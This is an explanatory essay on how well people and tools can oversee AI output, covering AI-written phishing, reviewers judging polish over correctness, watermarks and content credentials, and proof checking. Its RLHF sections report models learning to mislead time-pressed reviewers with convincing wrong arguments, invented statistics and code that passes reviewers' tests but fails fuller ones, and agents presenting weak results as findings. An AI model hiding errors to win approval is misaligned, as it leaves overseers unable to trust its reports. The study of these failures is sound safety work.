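Two trials show how quickly AI-written phishing improved. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 112 people. Between 19% and 28% clicked on a link in ordinary phishing emails, 30% to 44% in emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% in emails that people wrote using a set of rules about persuasion. Later that year, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested newer models on 101 people. The AI also searched the internet for information about each recipient. Its emails got 54% of recipients to click,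 the same as emails written by human experts. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% to click.

The groups were small, so the tie with the experts is only approximate. Unlike the ordinary emails, the AI emails also mentioned things that mattered to the recipient, so correct spelling alone would probably have had less effect. But criminals used to need time to research a personal message, and AI lets them send one to everybody with little effort.

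Teaching people to be more careful seems to help only slightly. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for them less often, but by less than two percentage points.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software can now imitate. Even correct answers would have been of limited use for detecting scams, because human callers can be scammers too.

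Email providers have therefore moved towards checking the sender instead of the wording. A company's mail server can digitally sign each message, and the recipient's provider checks the signature with the company's public key. The company can also publish instructions to reject messages that use its address but fail the check. Since February 2024, Google has required bulk senders to Gmail to set up such checks. These checks stop criminals from using a bank's exact address, but criminals can still register a similar address and sign their messages correctly, or send them from a real account they have broken into.

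A passkey protects the login itself. It is a private key that the user's device keeps for one website and uses to answer a fresh challenge at each login, much as a payment chip does. If a perfect copy of a bank's website has a different address, the browser won't use the bank's passkey there, and even a user who is fooled may have no password to give away. But a passkey can't stop a user from logging in to the real bank and sending money to a criminal.

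## Do reviewers of AI work judge its polish or its correctness?

Reviewers judge both polish and correctness, but seem to rely more on polish when they have little time or cannot test the work. In one experiment, training a model to win approval made its wrong answers more convincing but did not make it correct much more often. But newer models also make fewer mistakes, so approval can rise because the work is better, because it looks better, or both.

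A reviewer may rate a chatbot's answer, approve a change to a program or correct a research paper. The reviewer usually knows that AI made the work, so being able to tell AI work from human work doesn't help. The verdict determines what happens to that piece of work, and sometimes the developer also uses it to train the model.

### How training on approval removes visible errors

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

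1. People look at samples of the model's output and record which ones they approve of or prefer.
2. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those verdicts, because people are too slow and expensive to judge everything.
3. The main model produces many more outputs and the reward model scores them. The developer then adjusts the main model so that the kinds of output with high scores become more likely.

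The reward model learns from reviewers' judgments, so if reviewers seldom notice a certain kind of error, the model will seldom lower a score for it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 30% contain an error reviewers usually notice, and 20% contain one they usually miss. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of those with visible errors, and 90% of those with hidden errors. In every training round, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate.

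| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 68% | 71% |
| Answers with a visible error | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Answers with a hidden error | 20% | 27% | 28% |
| Answers approved | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 58% | 21% | 11% |

The model now gets 29% of its answers wrong, down from 50%. But nearly all the remaining errors are hidden, so reviewers now catch 11% of errors, down from 58%, even though they are as careful as before. More rounds would achieve almost nothing, because reviewers approve hidden errors as often as correct answers.

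The example is also fairly optimistic, because most of the answers that replace visible errors are correct. The model may hardly ever answer a question correctly if it is too hard, in which case training can only replace visible errors with hidden ones.

RLHF gives a model a score for every output, while a forger who has spent a note rarely learns who rejected it or why. RLHF can also produce convincing errors without anyone intending to deceive.

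### An experiment with short deadlines

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests.

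The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward matched reviewers' verdicts almost as well as reviewers matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

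Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it considerably changed the reviewers' verdicts. Wen and colleagues calculated the catch rate from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, rewarded on similar arguments | Reading, rewarded on Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
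| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Catch rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The reviewers' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

The researchers also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models were right more often, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less. This suggests that the problem came from what the researchers rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

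Before training, an argument for a wrong answer on the reading task might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it was more likely to support the wrong answer throughout, sometimes with invented statistics that reviewers found convincing.

Training made the programs harder to read, so "polish" describes the change poorly. Their logic was more tangled, and they had fewer of the small, separately named parts that help a reader find a mistake. But they contained fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and wrong programs could still pass the three to five tests that reviewers wrote. In one case, the reviewer had more reason to approve the worse of two programs. The trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the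 reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

These results come from models with about 7 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. Many of the problems were too hard for them, so they may have had few ways to earn approval other than hiding their mistakes. The programming reward was also deliberately weak. A developer who rewards a model for passing thorough tests is closer to the version that misled reviewers far less. But there may be no such tests for essays, advice or research plans, and human approval is often the only thing available to train on.

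### Length, references and a confident tone

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three reviewers rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat to 23 prompts, without knowing which chatbot wrote which. Two analysts then compared the ratings with their own reading of the answers.

The reviewers tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more references, whether or not the references were relevant or even existed. One reviewer called an answer too brief that the analysts considered clear and complete. In response to a prompt about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386, but the analysts did not find Gemini's answer proportionately better.

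In the last round, the prompts asked about things that did not exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place, and cited credible sources on related topics. In another answer, it correctly said that a UNESCO charter did not exist, but then listed changes in the area anyway. The analysts considered the list speculative and misleading, but none of the three reviewers reported it.

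The study is very small, and the reviewers belonged to the research team. The prompts and rating forms changed from round to round, and the longer answers differed from the shorter ones in ways other than length. The study believably describes how reviewers behave under a heavy load, but it can't show how much length alone adds to a rating.

Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people trusted an answer more if it contained a phrase such as "I am sure" or if it was longer, even when the longer answers were less accurate. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. They also describe a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site produced longer but worse answers. A preference that does little harm in a single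 rating can therefore do more once a developer trains a model on thousands of ratings.

### Approving code without comment

Professional programmers know their own code and can spend more than ten minutes reviewing a change, but they also have other changes waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company that had told its developers to double their output. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

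The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

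A silent approval may mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or only glanced at it. The company's records are somewhat reassuring, because the share of changes that reverted an earlier one did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-made change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the records miss undiscovered faults and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. A growing number of new changes also lowers the share that undo old ones. The evidence therefore counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would look much the same if hidden faults were slowly building up.

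The drop in human attention may have more to do with volume than with trust in AI-made code. In the public projects in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-made changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for most of it.

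### Experts with months to think

Reviewers who know a question thoroughly can be much harder to satisfy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and experiments by itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional funds for computing. The people who had spent months on the original papers then graded the results.

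The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings, although the experiments were too small to support them. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and software, had much the same problems.

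The papers had little polish to hide these faults. The graders found the writing dense and gave it 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. The result shows that experts can recognise weak AI research, but it doesn't show that they would still recognise it if the writing were excellent. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Ordinary peer reviewers have a few hours and often know less about the subject. Kirgis and colleagues describe two tests, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2025, the developers of the AI Scientist-v2 system submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.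 Given how much reviewers disagree, it is hard to tell whether that score reflected a sound paper, a well-written one or a lucky draw of reviewers.

### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

A research proposal is harder to judge than a paper because there are no results to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

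At first, when a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. One model had written and polished all the proposals, so the quality of the writing probably varied less than usual. That left the researchers to judge the substance, which they hardly agreed about.

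Transcripts of the discussions show some of the reasons the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Others involved differences of opinion, such as whether a technique would work in new situations (23%) or how to weigh importance against novelty and feasibility (21%).

The researchers also worked quickly. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. When *TASTE* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That criticism is reasonable if the test is meant to measure the best possible judgement, but busy people may spend even less than six minutes assessing an AI-written idea.

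Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of those preferences. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences, but only 48% with low reasoning effort. Most other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

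These scores measure agreement with the researchers' judgments, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. If the researchers shared a preference for a certain style, a model that ignored style would score lower. With 92 pairs, a model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Still, some of the models' mistakes clearly had superficial causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which one the researchers preferred by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

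An AI reviewer's strictness may also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. That is a d-prime of about 0.8, slightly less than the Dutch public achieved after seeing a picture of a banknote for half a second. A company that moves its reviews from people to AI may therefore still miss flaws, though different ones.

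### Better models also make fewer mistakes

More polished work is not necessarily worse on average. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) of 2%, compared with 9.4% for the previous model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the first version of the announcement gave 4.2% and 12.2%, and OpenAI kept changing the figure after the release. The exact rates are doubtful, but both versions show a large improvement.

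An improvement of that size can outweigh a large drop in reviewers' vigilance. Suppose reviewers caught 60% of the older model's inventions. At a rate of 9.4%, they would miss inventions in about 3.8 of every 100 outputs. With the newer model, they would miss them in only 2 of every 100, even if they caught none. Astra also does better on the figures first published, with 4.2 misses per 100 outputs against 4.9.

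AI agents have also done well on research tasks that software can score. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure that a polished write-up could not raise, such as how fast a small language model trains.

Trusting a newer model more than an older one is therefore reasonable, and a reviewer who does so is not necessarily falling for its style. But the average error rate is less helpful for judging a particular piece of work. People tend to give better models harder tasks, where the error rate may be well above the published one. Reviewers who rarely find an error may also stop looking carefully, as people do with banknotes. And a single hidden fault in a bank's software could matter more than a hundred invented details in casual conversations.

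### Telling the explanations apart

Reviewers' approval of AI work should rise if models are getting better, but also if their errors are getting harder to see. Separating these causes requires a measure of correctness that does not depend on the reviewers.

Researchers could test this with an experiment that varies polish and correctness independently. They would collect right and wrong answers to the same questions, write a plain and a polished version of each, and show every reviewer one version at random. Suppose reviewers approved 40% of the plain wrong answers, 60% of the polished wrong ones and 50% of the plain right ones. Polishing a plain wrong answer would then raise its approval rate by 20 percentage points, twice as much as correcting it.

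Such an experiment would measure how much reviewers rely on polish, but they may be right to do so if polished work is usually correct. Testing this would require a random sample of real work from several generations of models, on tasks of similar difficulty, with a thorough check of each item. If the share of wrong items falls and reviewers still catch the same proportion of them, the models have improved and the reviewers are as effective as before. If that proportion falls too, the remaining errors have become harder to see, even though there are fewer of them.

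A software company could do this now by picking a few hundred changes that reviewers had approved, including the silent approvals, and paying an engineer to spend a day on each. Research proposals would cost far more to check, because someone would have to carry out both the proposals that reviewers liked and those they turned down.

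## How far do watermarks and signed records establish where AI output came from?

A watermark or signed record can be strong evidence that a particular company's AI produced or edited something. A missing mark proves little, because many generators add none and marks often get lost. Neither method shows how much of the work the AI did, or whether the work is correct.

A digital watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator puts into its output for software to detect. Content credentials are a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited.

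### Counting green words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) showed how to hide a pattern in these choices in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

1. Software combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
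2. The random numbers divide the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the words, and a red list with the rest. A different previous word gives different lists.
3. The model raises the probabilities of the green words and then picks as usual.
4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green words. It doesn't need the model.

People who write without knowing the lists use green words about as often as chance predicts. In a text of T words, that means γT green words on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If the detector finds g green words, it calculates how many standard deviations that is above the average:

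z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text of 200 words contains 100 green ones. An unmarked text of that length would contain about 50 by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The excess of 50 gives a z of 50/6.1, or 8.2, a score that unmarked text would reach less than once in a trillion times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which here means at least 75 green words. They calculate a false-alarm rate of about 3 in 100,000, so a detector that checked a million human texts would wrongly flag about 30.

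### Text that hardly takes a mark

The model favours green words but can still use red ones, because a strict ban would cause mistakes. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but if "Obama" were red, a model that could not use red words would have to write something else. Instead, a green word's odds against a red one rise by a fixed factor, about 7.4 in one of the paper's settings. At that setting, if two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But a red word that had a 99% chance of coming next still has about a 97% chance. The pattern therefore builds up only where the model has more than one plausible next word.

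A well-known quotation or a standard line of code leaves hardly any choice of wording. A person and a model would write the same thing, so nobody could tell from the words alone which of them wrote it.

Short texts are hard to mark because a few extra green words could easily occur by chance. The table gives z for three lengths, again with γ at 0.25. About half the words might be green in loose prose, and little more than a quarter in code.

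| Green words | 50 words | 200 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 | 8.2 | 18.3 |
| 35% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 28% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Quadrupling the length of a text only doubles its z-score. A thousand words, 28% of them green, fall short of the threshold of 4, which fifty words of loose prose just pass.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each from a small model, with half the vocabulary green. The detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of those it missed were very predictable, typically passages the model had memorised from human writing and repeated almost word for word.

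Predictable phrases can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human article that repeats the name often enough could look machine-made. To address this, the researchers suggest counting each pair of words only once.

### Watermarks in current chatbots

The newer schemes are designed not to favour any words overall. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number would normally settle the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the last few words instead. Claude still uses both words as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices in a text match it. OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's own, and the key determines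 which set the model uses at each step.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. To test whether the watermark affects quality, Google DeepMind gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. These results weigh against critics' argument that any interference with word choice must make writing worse. The makers ran these tests themselves, and they could have missed a small effect, but probably not one that readers would care about.

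Detection is less reliable than in the 2023 experiment. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. That is a d-prime of about 3.2, well above the 2.4 that members of the Dutch public achieved when handling banknotes. After someone changes a quarter of the words, the catch rate drops to 17% and d-prime to about 1.4.

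Detection rates also vary by language. In a test described on its help pages, OpenAI used 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector caught 69.0% of the Spanish texts but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages where detection is weaker. Even in the best language, the detector caught less than 80% of texts, so the two tests presumably used different kinds of passages or settings.

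These rates are useful for estimating how much AI text a website contains, but much less suitable for accusing a person of using AI. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten of every 1,000 students who wrote their own essays.

### When a mark points to the wrong author

A person's own work can carry a genuine AI watermark. If a novelist asks Claude to translate her book, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the watermark even though the story is hers. If Claude only proofreads the book lightly, it chooses just a handful of words, probably too few for the watermark to be detected. Heavy editing falls between these cases, and Anthropic acknowledges that its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude heavily edited from text that Claude wrote.

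Someone might also forge a watermark to make it look as if a company's model had written a text. With the green-list method, anyone who has the key can find out which words are green and could write a text full of them. Publishing the key would let everyone check texts, but it would also make forgery easier. A company therefore has a good reason to keep the key secret and let people send texts to a detector, though they then have to trust the company's answer.

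Access to these text detectors is still limited. OpenAI accepts applications from research and academic institutions. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations among those who can apply, along with some businesses that need to check their own output. An ordinary reader who doubts an email can't check it for either company's watermark the way they could check a banknote's.

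### SynthID in pictures and sound

Pictures have more room for watermarks because software can slightly adjust their millions of pixels without anyone noticing. Google's SynthID does this for images and video, and makes similar inaudible changes to audio.

The system for images uses neural networks trained for watermarking. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report that a version for outside partners preserved a picture's appearance and survived common changes to the file better than the other published methods they tested for marking finished pictures. Google developed the system and ran the comparison, so independent results would be useful.

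By then, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, the company put its count at 180 billion images and videos (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The first figure included individual frames and the second apparently counted whole videos, so the real growth is probably even larger than the figures suggest.

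For more than a year, only selected testers could use Google's dedicated detector. On 7 October 2026, the company opened it to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the detector checks pictures, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and will soon cover Apple's. Sharing a detector saves people from guessing which company's tool to try. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the detector does not allow bulk queries. The article gives no reason, but unlimited checks would help someone find out which changes defeat the watermark.

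A SynthID mark may also come from an AI edit, so Simons's claim that the mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file is slightly too strong. A family photograph whose owner used AI to remove a passer-by could carry the same mark as an image generated entirely by AI.

### What content credentials record

A watermark can carry only a little information. Content credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, hold much more. They use the same kind of signature as a passport chip.

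1. The camera or program that makes a file writes a record of what it did and when.
2. It adds a hash, or fingerprint, of the file's contents and signs everything with a private key. The signer is usually the company that makes the tool or a publisher.
3. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted issuers.

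OpenAI's developer instructions include a sample result from checking a picture's credentials. It lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image", and the time of creation to the second, and it marks the credentials as trusted. "Trusted" means that the file matches the record and that the named company signed it, but the viewer still relies on that company to have recorded the truth.

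If someone alters the picture but leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches and the software reports a problem. But if a platform removes the record when a user uploads the file, the viewer sees an ordinary picture with no sign that it ever had credentials. People can also lose the record by taking a screenshot or changing the file format, usually without meaning to.

OpenAI therefore uses both watermarks and signed records for images, and describes the combination as more resilient than either method alone. If the record is missing, the watermark may still be there. The viewer might then learn that a picture came from an OpenAI tool, but not when it was made or what happened to it afterwards, because those details were lost with the record.

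### Marking the fake instead of the genuine

Central banks put security features in genuine notes, so a note without them is suspect. An AI watermark instead identifies the synthetic item and leaves genuine photographs unmarked. Someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph therefore only needs one without a watermark, and doesn't have to add something difficult as a banknote forger does.

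Generators that don't mark their output are easy to find. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many image tools have little incentive to adopt such standards. When a developer publishes a model, people can run it on their own computers, where nobody can ensure that the marking software stays on.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made, that 200 of those come from generators that add a watermark, and that a detector finds the watermark in 180. Of the 820 pictures without a detected watermark, 120 are AI-made, or about 15%, which is half the original 30%. Now suppose that all 300 come from people who want to deceive, and that only 30 of the pictures were made with a generator that adds watermarks. The detector finds 27, and 28% of the remaining pictures are AI-made, so the check barely helps against deliberate deception, where it is needed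 most.

Watermarks are more useful where nobody is trying to deceive. They can stop a newspaper from accidentally printing an AI illustration as a photograph, or help a developer keep AI text out of a new model's training data. They also catch careless deceivers, who may be numerous. Most forged euro notes, for comparison, have no security features or very poor ones.

A photograph signed in the camera is more like a banknote, because the photographer wants the mark to survive and a deceiver has to obtain a signature rather than avoid a watermark. According to daily.dev's summary of a Google announcement, the Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to attach content credentials natively, and Meta plans to label media captured with a camera.

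Many cameras still don't sign their pictures, so for now signatures mainly help people whose pictures have them, such as a news agency defending a genuine picture against claims that AI made it. Even then, a signature shows only that a camera took the picture, and the scene may be staged or the caption false.

### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the law in July, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August, although the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

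People who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, have a separate duty to label them clearly and visibly, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

That code of practice is voluntary and sets out practical ways to comply. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of them to the part for AI providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not the image company Midjourney or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The legal duty still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer their systems in the EU.

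The code does not require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words in English, or in snippets of computer code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. The exemption also makes sense because a watermark in such texts would often be too weak to detect. However, it covers most text messages and social media posts, and many phishing emails.

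California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU rules. It applies to AI services with more than a million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These services must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free detection tool. These duties don't cover text, as TechInformed notes. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record, according to GovBuddy's *AB 853*, a summary of the 2025 amendment.

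Another bill, SB 1000, proposed calling the detection tool a "disclosure verification tool", according to a California Assembly analysis. That name would be better because a tool that only looks for one company's marks cannot detect AI in general. Someone who gets a negative result from an "AI detection tool" could easily conclude that the picture is real.

The three largest American developers now offer the following.

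| | What carries a mark | What the public can check | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images, audio, exported PDFs; ChatGPT text in the EU | Images, audio and PDFs | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Anthropic | Text worldwide; supported image and other files | Files with Claude's content credentials | Eligible organisations and some businesses |
| Google | Images, video and audio | Images, video and audio, including some partners' | Developers who use the open-source SynthID Text |

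OpenAI's business customers can also switch on text watermarks outside the EU. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, so an EU rule has changed what Claude users in Brazil or Japan receive. Developers can use Google's open-source software to add and detect their own text watermarks, but that doesn't give them the key to anyone else's.

Early compliance was patchy. After the laws took effect in August, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at thirteen companies whose services were popular enough to come under California's law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator, which should be a detector's easiest task. A negative result from any of the other five was therefore weak evidence that an image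 hadn't come from that company's generator. Google has since opened its SynthID detector to the public, and other companies may have improved too.

### Do people use the labels?

Few people seem to check for watermarks themselves. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the SynthID check in its Gemini app 50 million times, according to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*. That is one check for every 2,000 marked items, and some of the checks must have been on unmarked files. The ratio isn't as bad as it looks, because most pictures never give anyone a reason to check them, just as people rarely check their banknotes.

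Google is adding the check to its search engine and the Chrome browser, which should help people who already have doubts. For everyone else, a platform would have to read the mark itself and show a label. Invisible marks let platforms do this but don't guarantee that they will. OpenAI tells its customers that watermarks and credentials do not replace any visible notice the law may require.

Some evidence suggests that people react to labels. According to Uuk's newsletter, which summarises his comments from POLITICO, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to research showing that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI made it. The summary gives no figures. If the effect is real, people must notice at least some labels and believe them enough to behave differently, and publishers and advertisers would have a reason to make their labels as discreet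 as the law allows.

Engagement is a poor measure of belief, though. Someone may scroll past a labelled video because AI videos bore them, and still believe what it showed. Someone else may share a labelled picture because it is funny. To find out whether labels correct false beliefs, researchers would have to ask people afterwards whether they think the event happened.

It is also unclear how many people would notice a small label. The banknote experiments are discouraging, since even people looking for fakes directed most of their glances away from the hologram. If labels become common, people may start to treat unlabelled pictures as genuine, which would help anyone using an unmarked generator. Counting the labels on a platform won't reveal whether people are making this assumption.

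### What origin tells an overseer

Knowing where a piece of work came from can help a reviewer decide what to check, even though none of these methods tests whether the work is right. OpenAI says its own signals do not guarantee accuracy. Suppose a company discovers that one version of a model has been mishandling currency conversions since September. If its records show that this version wrote 400 of the 5,000 AI-written reports on file, engineers can recheck those 400 first. Without the records, they would have to recheck everything or guess. Content credentials suit this purpose because they can identify the model and the time, whereas a text watermark may show only that one of the company's models was involved.

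Knowing the origin also helps a reviewer judge how much weight to give a second opinion. Two analyses from the same model may agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. If an organisation requires a person to review AI work, a strong watermark in the written review suggests that an AI wrote or heavily edited it. The reviewer may have read everything carefully and used AI only to tidy the wording, but the organisation would have good reason to ask how the review was done.

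The developers' marks are not enough to trace work to a particular agent. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's marks identify the user, which protects privacy but means that fifty agents running on the same model all leave the same watermark. A company that wants to know which agent changed a file has to keep its own log. It could give each agent a separate signing key and store the log where the agents cannot edit it. Such logs matter most for software, because code is hard to watermark and many agents mainly write code.

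## What can a reviewer check when good and bad AI work look alike?

A reviewer can check for things that are easy to provide when the work is correct and impossible to provide when it is wrong, such as a proof that a program can verify or the result of running some code. Mathematical proofs now have something close to a banknote's security feature, but most other work does not. There, reviewers have to rely on partial checks, and can use random audits and planted errors to estimate how much they miss.

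### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail for a program to check every step. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is the part of the software that decides whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Style and reputation don't affect the result, so a mistake fails the check however well it is written.

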